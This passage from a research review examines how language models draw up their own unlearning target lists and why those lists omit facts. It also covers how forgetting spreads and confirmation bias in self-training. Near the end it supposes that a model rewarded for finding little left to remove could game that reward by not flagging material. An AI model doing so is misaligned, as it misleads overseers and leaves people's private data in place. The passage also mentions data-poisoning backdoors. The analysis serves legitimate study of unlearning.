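However good the consistency check is, it works on a list that already exists. If $Q$ is the set of pairs before the check and $F$ the set after it, then

$$F = \{(q,a) \in Q : h(q,a) < 0.7\} \subseteq Q$$

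A fact outside $Q$ has no question, so the model never gets five chances to answer. Asking again finds a few more facts, but it starts from those the model has already named. If the list for the woman in the earlier example includes nothing about her health, GPT-4o has no illness to generate questions about.

The check also lets through any mistake the model makes every time. Kim and colleagues intend this, because the model would otherwise keep giving users the same false information. That seems right for a privacy request, since a false claim can harm someone as much as a true one, but it means that consistency is weak evidence of truth.

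*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how poorly an error detector can perform when a model repeats the same mistake. The paper tested whether various detectors could tell correct answers from errors that a model repeated in all of 15 random samples. One detector, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors. In larger models, the varying errors became much rarer, while the repeated ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so using a more capable model will not necessarily solve the problem.

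### Having the model verify its own answers

An earlier method relies even more on the model's judgement of itself. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, had the model write questions about a person and answer each with its most probable reply. The model then judged each question-answer pair five times by choosing "Yes" or "No", with the order of the options shuffled. Only pairs judged "Yes" all five times entered the forget set. Later work calls this method DirectQA.

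Asking a model to judge its own answers does not solve the problem of stable errors. When Tan and colleagues had models rate the truth of their own answers, the ratings scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on repeated errors, which is better than semantic entropy but far from reliable. Like the CONFS check, five rounds of "Yes" or "No" can remove items from the list but cannot add any.

Ma and colleagues also measured what it takes to get a longer list of questions from the model. They kept asking for new questions about a TOFU author until the list reached a given size, then compared it with the 20 known question-answer pairs about that author.

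| Pairs wanted | Knowledge coverage | Average rounds of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.209 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.307 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 0.366 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 0.415 | 35.8 |

Coverage rose by about 0.018 per round between 10 and 20 pairs, but by less than 0.003 per round between 30 and 40. Knowledge coverage is more lenient than recall because it gives partial credit for similar text, so 0.415 is not comparable with the 0.378 from CONFS. Each generated pair can count towards only one of the 20 known pairs, so 10 pairs could not have scored above 0.5. That limit no longer applies with 40 pairs, but coverage was still well under half.

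Diminishing returns mean that finding the last few facts by asking repeatedly takes many queries. They don't prove that the model has a blind spot, because anyone drawing at random from a fixed collection will see more and more repeats.

The missing facts weakened unlearning. Ma and colleagues applied negative preference optimisation, with training on a retain set, once to the 20 known pairs and once to 20 pairs that the model had written. The average probability of the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.03 with the known pairs, but only to 0.51 with the self-written pairs. When they swapped more known pairs into the self-written set and kept its size at 20, the model forgot more under most unlearning methods, without additional harm to its other abilities. Making the self-written set larger also improved forgetting, but with most methods it reduced the model's general ability, probably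 because a larger set meant more unlearning steps.

### Following associations

Another way to get more out of a model is to use one memory as the cue for the next. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, do this with MAGE, which needs only a name or a short description that identifies the person. It queries the model ten times, extracts names, dates and titles from the answers, and scores each item $v$ by how often it appears:

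$$s(v) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}\left[v \in \text{Entities}(y_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer, and the bracket equals 1 if it mentions $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. On TOFU, MAGE keeps items with a score of at least 0.3. It then prompts the model to explain how each of these relates to the person and collects new items from the answers, building a graph of associations that extends up to three steps from the name. MAGE samples paths through this graph and turns neighbouring items into questions whose answer is always the target, such as "Which artist released 'Blank Space' in 2014?"

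The frequency threshold removes noise, but it also tends to remove facts the model recalls only occasionally. Suppose a fact turns up in 10% of the model's answers, independently each time. In ten answers, it has a 65% chance of appearing at least once but only a 7% chance of appearing three or more times.

Li and colleagues compared MAGE with DirectQA on one TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, by checking eight groups of attributes from his profile. DirectQA had answers for three, one of which was wrong. MAGE had answers for six, including his birth year, a prize and several books, but it also gave a second birth year and some titles that are not in the profile. MAGE missed his parents' jobs, which DirectQA had found, and neither method recorded his gender.

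Li and colleagues say that MAGE can miss attributes that do not revolve around an entity. This fits how the method works, since a prize or a book has a name that can become a point in the graph, whereas "florist" is an ordinary noun. One author is a very small sample, but this looks more like a blind spot than bad luck, because the same mechanism would produce the same omission for the next author. It would also affect the woman whose medical history should be removed. The graph might include an illness with a distinctive name but omit the fact that she is often ill.

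MAGE offers further evidence that coverage matters. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues required the forget set to cover at least about 90% of the graph. When they lowered the requirement, unlearning weakened, while knowledge of related people and things stayed fairly stable. But they measured coverage against a graph that the model itself had produced, so a fact missing from the graph could not lower measured coverage.

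Results differ on how much false inclusions matter. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label the questions in MAGE's forget sets for real celebrities as correct or incorrect, then unlearned mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% correct. The proportion hardly affected the outcome. Kim and colleagues found that precision mattered a great deal. The model's error on other TOFU authors started at 0.45 and rose by 0.11 with the CONFS set and by 3.53 with free recall, where 91% of the facts were not among the known ones.

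The design of MAGE's questions may explain much of the difference. The answer is always the target's name, and the method computes its loss only on the answer, so even a question containing a false claim trains the model away from that name. In contrast, a made-up birth year for an obscure author gives a CONFS-style method no real knowledge to remove. Fame probably matters too, because a false statement about a celebrity is still likely to relate to something the model knows.

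### Knowledge that a direct question does not reach

The TOFU model could answer nearly every known question, so its omissions came from the open-ended request. Real models also fail to produce some of the facts they hold, even when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the article up to that point. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet when they couldn't reason first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the 2,150 facts.

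That standard is demanding because a model had to answer four questions about each fact correctly, two of them in reverse, such as which band played its first concert at a certain club instead of where the band first played. A model that fails one of the four might still mention the fact in a list. Still, frontier models encoded popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, while their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. This gap is a problem for privacy requests because most people who ask for deletion are obscure.

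Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. A reasoning model might therefore name more of what it knows than Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that CONFS simply prompts for a numbered list. Sampling more answers is less promising. For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out* (2025), all 1,000 answers that a model generated were wrong. Judging by its internal scores, the model knew the right answer to some of these questions but almost never generated it. A forget set made from those 1,000 answers would omit those facts.

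The test can have the same weakness. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write the RWKU test questions from Wikipedia, which makes them independent of the forget text. They then kept only the questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, to make sure it had the knowledge, but this also discards any fact that the model holds and fails to recall. Self-written text did well on the remaining questions. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered the score of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 51.8 to 21.6 with self-written text and to 42.2 with text from Wikipedia. On Llama-3 the two sources were about equal, at 41.9 and 41.4. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia covers more about each person but includes a lot of irrelevant material. If so, the model's own text may work better for facts it recalls easily but still omit facts it has trouble recalling.

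### Persons and procedures

All of these forget sets describe people or things with names. CONFS needs facts of the form "this person, this attribute, this value", and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that long narratives and procedural knowledge would need a different treatment. A hazardous procedure depends on the order of its steps, on quantities, and on knowing what to do when a step fails. A model could list every ingredient and piece of equipment but leave out the troubleshooting, and nobody has a list of 400 known pairs to check the answer against. Safety training may also make a model withhold information, as it may have when Llama3 wrote its own biosecurity textbook. The 38% figure is for fictitious authors, and there is no comparable figure for biology or computer security.

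## Does forgetting spread to what the targets left out?

An incomplete list of targets may not matter much if unlearning spreads to related facts. For example, the model listed six of the invented woman's ten facts, none of them about her health. If unlearning her address and old school also weakened the model's memory of her diagnosis, a list covering 60% of the facts could be enough. Otherwise, the model would still remember the diagnosis, however thoroughly the listed facts were erased.

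Forgetting that spreads to private facts the list left out can also spread to ordinary facts the model should keep, because nothing in the update separates the two. A drop in the model's recall of the omitted facts therefore counts as spread only if it is larger than the drop in its recall of the facts the developer wanted to keep. Otherwise the model has just become worse in general.

### When a step on one fact changes another

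Kim and colleagues turn this comparison into a measurement. If $F$ is the forget set, $O$ the omitted facts and $R$ the retained facts, the spread is the rise in error on $O$ minus the rise on $R$, each estimated as before from the step size $\eta$ and the inner product of two gradients:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(O) - \Delta\mathcal{L}(R) \approx \eta\left(\langle g_F, g_O\rangle - \langle g_F, g_R\rangle\right)$$

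For a small example, imagine a model with three weights. One matters only to the requested facts, one only to the omitted facts, and one to every question about a person. With $\eta = 0.01$, a step on the requested facts has these effects:

| Facts | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 0, 1) | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | (3, 0, 1) | 10 | 0.10 |
| Omitted | (0, 3, 1) | 1 | 0.01 |
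| Retained | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.01 |

The error on the omitted facts rises, but no more than the error on the retained facts, so the spread is zero. If the omitted facts also depended on the first weight, with a gradient of (2, 2, 1), the inner product would be 7. Their error would then rise by 0.07, and the spread would be 0.06.

Facts that the model never learned might have a gradient of (0, 0, 4), which falls entirely on the shared weight. If they make up half of the forget set, the average gradient becomes (1.5, 0, 2.5). Forgetting then slows, because a step raises the error on the requested facts by only 0.07, and the side damage grows, because the error on the retained facts rises by 0.025 instead of 0.01.

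Real models have billions of weights, and few if any of them are used for only one fact. The approximation also holds for only one small step, because the gradients change as the weights do. Kim and colleagues therefore recalculated the inner products at every step of their experiment.

### Other facts about the same person

In that experiment, the request covered half of what the model had learned about each target author. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer as gradient ascent went on.

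| Steps | Requested facts | Omitted facts, same authors | Retained facts, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts were about the same people as the targets, but this made almost no difference to how much the model forgot them. By the end, scores on the omitted facts had fallen by 0.372 and scores on the retained facts about other authors by 0.337, so general damage accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall. At step 24, the omitted facts were slightly better preserved than the retained ones. The wording of the model's answers also overlapped with the reference answers to a similar degree, ending at 0.631 for omitted facts and 0.640 for retained facts.

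When the request also included facts that the model had never seen, the intended forgetting started more slowly, as in the three-weight example, and the requested facts were still at 0.983 after twelve steps. After sixty steps, the requested facts were at 0.292, the omitted facts at 0.382 and the other authors at 0.412. The omitted facts fell much further than before, but the score for the other authors fell almost as far, and the probability of correct answers about real authors, already low, dropped from 0.058 to 0.004. A developer who checked only the omitted facts might miss this damage and conclude that the longer list had worked.

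The result also held for the much larger forget sets that Kim and colleagues built by questioning the model. The spread to omitted facts was between −0.01 and 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the size of a step's direct effect on the requested facts. The larger the share of unknown facts in a list, the more their gradient overlapped with that of the retained facts. The similarity was 0.84 for the free-recall set, where unknown facts made up 91% of the list, 0.46 for the RWKU-style set (68%) and 0.28 for the CONFS set (54%).

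### Records in a common format

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, seem to have found the opposite. They used about 500,000 emails that a federal regulator had made public from the American energy company Enron. They extracted personal details such as email addresses and turned each into a question using the template "Tell me the [PII type] of [PERSON]". They trained a small Llama model on the records, listed some for unlearning, and tested the listed and unlisted records separately. In one test, they just asked the question. In another, they first trained the model further on 50 examples, as an attacker might. The table shows how many details the model gave away when the list covered 20% of the records.

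| Model | Asked directly, listed / unlisted | After further training, listed / unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% of all records | 60.6% of all records |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% / 0.4% | 54.3% / 54.7% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.5% / 0.5% | 56.8% / 58.2% |
| Representation misdirection | 0% / 0% | 18.3% / 20.3% |
| Never trained on the records | 0.02% of all records | 13.1% of all records |

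When asked directly, the model revealed details from unlisted records as rarely as from listed ones. With gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, listing just 5% of the records was enough to bring both rates below 1%. But the forgetting was shallow, as further training restored 50% to 70% of the details in both groups. Representation misdirection produced deeper forgetting but cut the model's score on questions about news articles from 27.4 to 8.4. The 13.1% for a model that never saw the records probably reflects guessing, since a work email address can often be guessed from a name.

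Those news articles were also the only retained material in the experiment, which explains much of the conflict with Kim and colleagues. Gradient ascent may have damaged the model's ability to answer any question of the form "Tell me the email address of...". The model would then fail on the unlisted records but still answer the news questions. To detect this, the experiment would need to include records in the same format among the material to be retained. Kim and colleagues had such a comparison in their other authors, and performance on those authors fell along with performance on the omitted facts. Both results are consistent with forgetting that spreads to similar questions, no matter whom they concern. This spread looks like success unless the experiment also tests similar material that the model was supposed to keep, in which case it looks like damage.

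The two models had also learned the facts to different degrees. The Enron model gave only 14.5% of the details before unlearning, so a small change could stop it from giving any, while the model in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave every answer with near certainty. Chen and colleagues also repeated their test on TOFU's fictitious authors, and gradient ascent again reduced direct answers to zero for both listed and unlisted facts. But the test covered only dates and places of birth, so a list of 20% of these facts very probably included both types of question.

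The studies support the same explanation of how forgetting spreads. For gradient ascent, the similarity between an unlisted record's gradient and those of the listed records predicted how much the model forgot that record (correlation 0.73), while closeness in the network of who emailed whom did not (−0.05). After unlearning, the model was about 42 times as likely as before to produce one well-connected person's details.

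Chen and colleagues used this to choose a better list, unlearning only the 10% of records whose gradients best matched the average of all the records. Further training then recovered 32% of the details, about the same as after unlearning a random half. However, the method requires the average gradient of everything that should be removed, so it can only shorten a list that is already complete.

### Words missing from a passage

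Gaps inside an example seem to matter much less. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid a random share of the tokens in each forget passage before applying representation misdirection to Zephyr-7B. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 63.9% to 32.3% with complete passages, and to 33.8% with 30% of the tokens hidden. Guessing scores 25%. The questions that the two unlearned models failed overlapped by over 93%. Forgetting became noticeably weaker when more than 30% of the tokens were hidden.

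To explain this, Wang and colleagues had a language model mark the words in each passage that mattered most to biosecurity. Unlearning from those words alone worked about as well as unlearning from the whole text. Most of the marked words survived the masking, so a passage about a virus is still recognisably about that virus with a third of its words blanked out. This may be because important terms recur and only one copy has to remain.

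Another of their tests bears more directly on self-written targets. They had the model rewrite every passage in its own words before unlearning. Unlearning on these rewrites reduced accuracy to 31.4%, slightly lower than with the originals, so a model's phrasing is not a problem in itself. But the model had each original passage to work from, whereas a model that writes its forget set from only a subject's name or title has to produce the content itself.

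### Bad training data that nobody found

Developers of image classifiers face a similar problem when someone has tampered with their training data and they find only some of the bad examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) defined the task as removing the effect of every bad example by using the ones developers have identified. Popular methods failed to restore accuracy unless developers had found nearly all the bad data. Retraining without the identified examples, the usual gold standard for unlearning, also failed because the model learned the same fault from the bad examples still in the data.

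The one exception was selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the identified examples. It worked with only a partial list of the poisoned images in a BadNet attack, where someone adds a small pattern to training images so that the classifier later mislabels images that contain the pattern.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, write that existing methods degrade rapidly once developers have identified less than 80% of the bad data. Their own method, RELOAD, restored high accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when they had identified only ten of 100 poisoned images. It saves the gradient for the whole training set at the end of training, and later recovers the forget set's gradient by subtraction:

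$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{forget}}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{retain}})$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set, and trains the model again on the retained data. Ten images can probably stand in for the other ninety because all hundred carry the same fault and so depend on the same weights. A woman's address and her diagnosis share no such fault, so targeting one may not make the model forget the other.

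### Facts that give the target away

A list of targets can correctly include a fact but omit other facts that imply it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Harry Potter. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both. The paper's method, DUMIC, searches for chains of facts that might imply a target by prompting the model about related people and things. A language model then checks that each chain does imply the target. Finally, DUMIC adds to the forget set the facts that together break every chain, choosing those in which the model has the least total confidence.

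Suppose the model has confidence 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.95 and 0.6 for the same two facts about their mother, Molly. Removing all four facts would remove a total confidence of 3.15. Removing only the lower-confidence fact in each chain removes 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and leaves the facts that Ron is Arthur and Molly's son in the model.

Wang, Niu and colleagues unlearned 100 such targets and scored how far the supporting chains had weakened, from 0 for no change to 1 for every chain broken. They measured a chain's strength by the model's confidence in its least certain fact. With gradient ascent on Qwen3.5-27B, the score was 0.80 when the list held only the targets, 0.93 with DUMIC's additions and 0.96 with every supporting fact the search had found. On Gemma4-31B the scores were 0.55, 0.69 and 1.00, but removing every supporting fact also cut that model's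 score on a reasoning test from 0.81 to zero.

The chains behind the 0.80 score exclude the target itself, so forgetting apparently did spread to the supporting facts, though 88.5% of the answers about neighbouring facts outside the chains stayed the same. Some of this spread may be an artefact of the test. Losing one fact is enough to break a whole chain, and some of the 100 targets probably sit in each other's chains, since they are closely connected and come from one series of books. The spread also depended heavily on how the weights were changed. When Wang, Niu and colleagues trained only small added matrices instead of the full Qwen model, unlearning the targets alone gave scores between −0.64 and 0.11 across five methods. A negative score means that the chains became stronger.

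DUMIC also misses some chains, because it finds most of them by asking the model, and it cannot cut a chain it has not found. Reading further candidates from the model's intermediate activations raised the share of targets with a valid chain from 76% to 93% on Gemma and from 91% to 96% on Qwen. Even then, the search found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma, compared with 2,794 from a map of relations that the researchers built from the books.

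### Training a model to absorb unlabelled examples

The strongest evidence of useful spread comes from models whose developers planned for it before training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside part of a network and arranged training so that examples labelled for forgetting mainly updated that part, which they later deleted. The network also learned unlabelled examples of the same material largely in that part, an effect they call absorption. They suggest that the labelled examples first build features in the set-aside part, and that these features then help predict similar unlabelled text, leaving little error to drive learning elsewhere.

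One test of this used a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, deleting the part of the model set aside for them removed more of what it had learned about forests and trees than filtering out the labelled stories and training on the rest. The deletion also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed to the deleted part.

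Absorption can reach beyond the labelled words. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also aligned with that dimension. In a larger model, they routed 20 virology terms to one part of the model, then deleted that part, repaired the model briefly and retrained it on two virology passages. Its error on hazardous biology text was still 0.182 higher than at the start, compared with 0.032 higher on general web text. Excluding the 20 terms from the calculation reduced the first increase only to 0.171. General web text is an easy comparison, though, and the test doesn't show whether the model kept its knowledge of ordinary biology.

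Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlabelled material escapes absorption in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which means about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

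A harder test used Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The labels applied to whole articles, so any biology in an article on medicine or chemistry went unlabelled. At the same level of general performance, the method left the model worse at biology than filtering out the biology articles did, and worse even than also filtering out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining on biology, compared with 13 million after representation misdirection. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

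The largest models had 254 million parameters in Shilov and colleagues' work and 700 million in Cloud and colleagues', and both groups judged knowledge mainly by prediction error. More importantly for self-directed unlearning, absorption has to be built in from the start of training, so it can't help a developer who asks a finished model to choose what it should forget.

### When a whole kind of content is missing

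Forgetting can spread to what a target list left out when something on the list resembles it. A masked passage still identifies its subject, an unlisted Enron record has listed counterparts with identical wording, poisoned images share a fault, and nearly all Spanish text shares a vocabulary. If a model lists 38% of what it knows, as with CONFS, and the rest is missing at random, many of the missing facts will have similar facts on the list. A blind spot is a different kind of gap because it leaves those similar facts off the list too.

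The absorption experiments come closest to testing this, because the word "California" is a narrow label and the biology in a medical article differs somewhat from the biology in a biology article. But these gaps were small compared with the gap in a list that contains nothing about health. None of the experiments on finished models left a whole kind of fact off the list. A direct test would be to teach a model the addresses, jobs and illnesses of a few hundred fictitious people, then unlearn the addresses and jobs of twenty of them. If forgetting spreads in a useful way, the model should forget the illnesses of those twenty more than everyone else's.

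The gradient results suggest that forgetting would not spread to omitted facts just because they concern the same person. Forgetting spread between facts with similar gradients, and that similarity had little to do with whom the facts concerned. Unlearning the woman's address would therefore probably damage the model's memory of other people's addresses more than its memory of her diagnosis.

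## What happens when a model's errors are fed back into its own training?

If the first list leaves out a whole kind of fact, forgetting is unlikely to spread to it, so a developer might have the edited model draw up a new list and then run unlearning again. Whether that helps depends on what happens to the selector's mistakes from one round to the next. Hardly anyone has studied this in unlearning. The nearest well-studied case is semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains partly on labels it assigned itself.

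### Training on one's own guesses

A developer with a few thousand labelled photographs and many more without labels can train a classifier on the labelled ones, use it to predict labels for the rest, and then train it on those predictions as if they were true. Each predicted label is called a pseudo-label. The method often works because most of the predictions are right and the extra photographs add variety to the training data. But training on a wrong pseudo-label raises the classifier's confidence in that label, so it will probably make the same error next time. Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias.

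Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network trained on the labelled photographs alone for a while, then on all of them, and it revised its pseudo-labels after every pass through the data. They tried two remedies. Mixup blends pairs of photographs, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

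$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

With $\delta = 0.7$, the network might be trained on a picture that is 70% cat and 30% ship, labelled in the same proportions. This discourages fully confident predictions. The other remedy guarantees at least 16 correctly labelled photographs in every batch of 100. The table shows the share of validation photographs the network misclassified.

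| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| With at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 4,000 labels, pseudo-labels alone did reasonably well, and mixup removed more than a third of the remaining errors. With 500 labels, the network trained with pseudo-labels got more than half of the photographs wrong. Arazo and colleagues also trained a network on only 500 labelled photographs, and it got 43.64% of the test set wrong. The set-ups differed slightly, but leaving out the unlabelled photographs would probably have worked better than training the network on its own guesses about them.

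Each batch needed a guaranteed number of true labels because the pseudo-labels far outnumbered them. With 500 true labels, a random batch of 100 photographs contained about one. But when each batch had to include 64, the error rose again to 19.40%, perhaps because the network kept seeing the same few photographs.

Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about the photographs it got wrong. For $M_t$ such photographs after pass $t$, with $h_c(x_m)$ as the probability the network gives to class $c$, their measure is

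$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\sum_{c=1}^{10}\frac{1}{10}\log h_c(x_m)$$

If the network spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes, $r_t$ is 2.30. If it puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others, $r_t$ is 4.15. The measure rose steeply when the network trained on plain pseudo-labels, and both remedies limited the increase. Confidence therefore became a less reliable guide to mistakes as training went on. If a selector also became more certain about the items it wrongly left out, its mistakes would be just as hard to correct by looking for low-confidence decisions.

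### Which true labels help

Confirmation bias can appear suddenly as the number of true labels falls. In *Training from a Better Start Point* (2022), Wen, Pizarro and Williams trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Its final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 20, 10 or 5 true labels per crescent, but much less accurate with 2. Supplying better pseudo-labels for a short period helped most at the start of training, because the network corrected few of its mistakes later. If target lists behave similarly, a good first list will help more than several rounds of revision.

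Which images get true labels matters as well as how many do. In *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) built three collections of handwritten digits. In one, half of the digits were rare, and in another, many images were ambiguous. For the third, they sorted the images of each digit into 300 groups, filled most of the collection with slightly altered copies from one group, and kept a single image from each of the others. Labelling more images at random did not overcome confirmation bias, and in some cases the network did worse than one trained on the labelled images alone. Choosing the images deliberately, for instance by picking those the network classified with low confidence or those that differed from the images already labelled, gave much better results.

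The lopsided digits resemble a blind spot. An unusual way of writing a 7 belongs to the class of sevens, but a developer can't learn from the label "7" that this style exists. Similarly, a developer can't learn from a request to remove everything about a woman that her health is a separate topic the model might leave out. Random checks can easily miss a small group. If one kind of content makes up 1% of the material, the chance that 50 random true labels include none of it is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

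### When errors multiply

Repeated self-labelling can make errors grow exponentially. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved this for linear classifiers applied to data that changes a little in each round. Their loss is a number between 0 and 1 that is at least as large as the share of mistakes. If a classifier $\theta$ has loss $L(\theta, P)$ on the old data $P$, and it labels new data $Q$ to train its successor $\theta'$, then

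$$L(\theta', Q) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta, P) + \alpha^* + \text{sampling error}$$

Here $\rho$ is how far the data has moved, $1/R$ is the margin that training tries to keep between the data and the boundary separating the classes, and $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any such classifier could achieve on the new data. If the data moves by half the margin, $\rho R$ is 0.5 and the old loss can grow fourfold in one round.

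This is an upper limit, but Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the growth occurs. If the loss starts at $\alpha_0$, it is at least $\frac{1}{2}2^T\alpha_0$ after $2T$ rounds, until it reaches 0.5. A loss of 1% becomes at least 16% after ten rounds and 32% after twelve, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Their experiments went better than this worst case. A classifier trained to tell male from female pupils in American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on portraits from those years, but only 75% accurate on those from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it on its own labels for the later portraits raised this to 77%, while retraining it in steps through the years in between raised it to 84%. So repetition can help if each step is small enough for most of the new labels to be right.

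The 84% also depended on regularisation, which limits the size of the weights. Without it, accuracy on the late portraits fell back to 77%, even with the same number of training photographs. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model's predictions already match the labels it assigned, so training on those labels need not change them. The same applies to a selector, so agreement between its old and new lists is no evidence that either is complete.

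### When neighbours correct an error

Self-training can also remove errors without anyone supplying the right answers. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) give conditions under which this happens in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They call two examples neighbours if small changes, such as cropping a photograph, could make them nearly the same. The model is trained both to fit the pseudo-labels and to give the same answer before and after small changes. When a wrongly labelled photograph has many correctly labelled neighbours, they pull the model's answer for it towards the right one.

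The key condition is that every small group has a large enough neighbourhood. If $P_i(V)$ is the share of class $i$ that falls in a group $V$, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the group together with its neighbours, the condition is

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

for every group no larger than the worst share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. That share must be under a third, and $c$ must be more than 3. The classifier that best meets the two aims then satisfies

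$$\text{Err}(\text{new}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(\text{old}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of examples so close to another class that a small change would alter their true label. Suppose that 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, and that each group's neighbourhood is at least six times its size. The new error is then at most 4% plus the term for overlapping classes. At $c = 3$ the first term equals the old error, so the guarantee promises no improvement.

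If the members of a wrongly labelled group have no neighbours outside it, the group's neighbourhood is the group itself, so $c$ is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. The error is also likely to persist, because the wrong labels match both the pseudo-labels and each other, so neither training aim penalises them. Correcting them would create disagreement with the pseudo-labels without improving consistency. Other features of the network might still lead it to the right answer.

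The analysis concerns images and classifiers, and it does not establish what would count as a neighbour among facts. If it applies to facts even roughly, repeated training would correct scattered omissions better than a blind spot. When a model names one of the woman's schools but omits another, the school it named is a close example that can help correct the omission. But this kind of training rewards consistency, so it would be less likely to correct a model that treats all of her medical details as irrelevant.

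### Language models that vote on their own answers

Language models now label their own training data on a large scale, mostly to improve their reasoning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a simple version. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the model is rewarded for each answer that matches it. The updated model then labels the next batch in the same way. This can work at first because the most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt.

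The reward strengthens whichever answer the model gives most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised training, the probability of that answer goes to 1 whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, with the rest scattered. Training would reduce its share of correct answers from 35% to almost zero.

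Real training can fail more badly than that, because the model may settle on one answer that wins every vote. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority-vote pseudo-labels improved briefly and then collapsed to nearly zero, although the reward had quickly reached its highest level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after 846 training steps. In a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it correctly calculated the maximum speed of a wheel but again answered 0. The model received the full reward because all its attempts ended in the same answer.

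These models could evidently still do the calculations, but their labels no longer reflected that ability. Something similar could happen in unlearning if a developer rewarded a model for finding little left to remove. The model could earn that reward either by forgetting the material or by failing to flag it.

Researchers have several ways to make the votes more reliable. *Co-rewarding* avoided the collapse by comparing answers to reworded questions, or by taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other methods that discard uncertain labels or step in when the right answer is disappearing from the vote. It concludes that these methods reduce confirmation bias, but that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers. An answer the model never gives can't win a vote. The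 question of when training without labels works "remains unsettled", according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

### A little outside information

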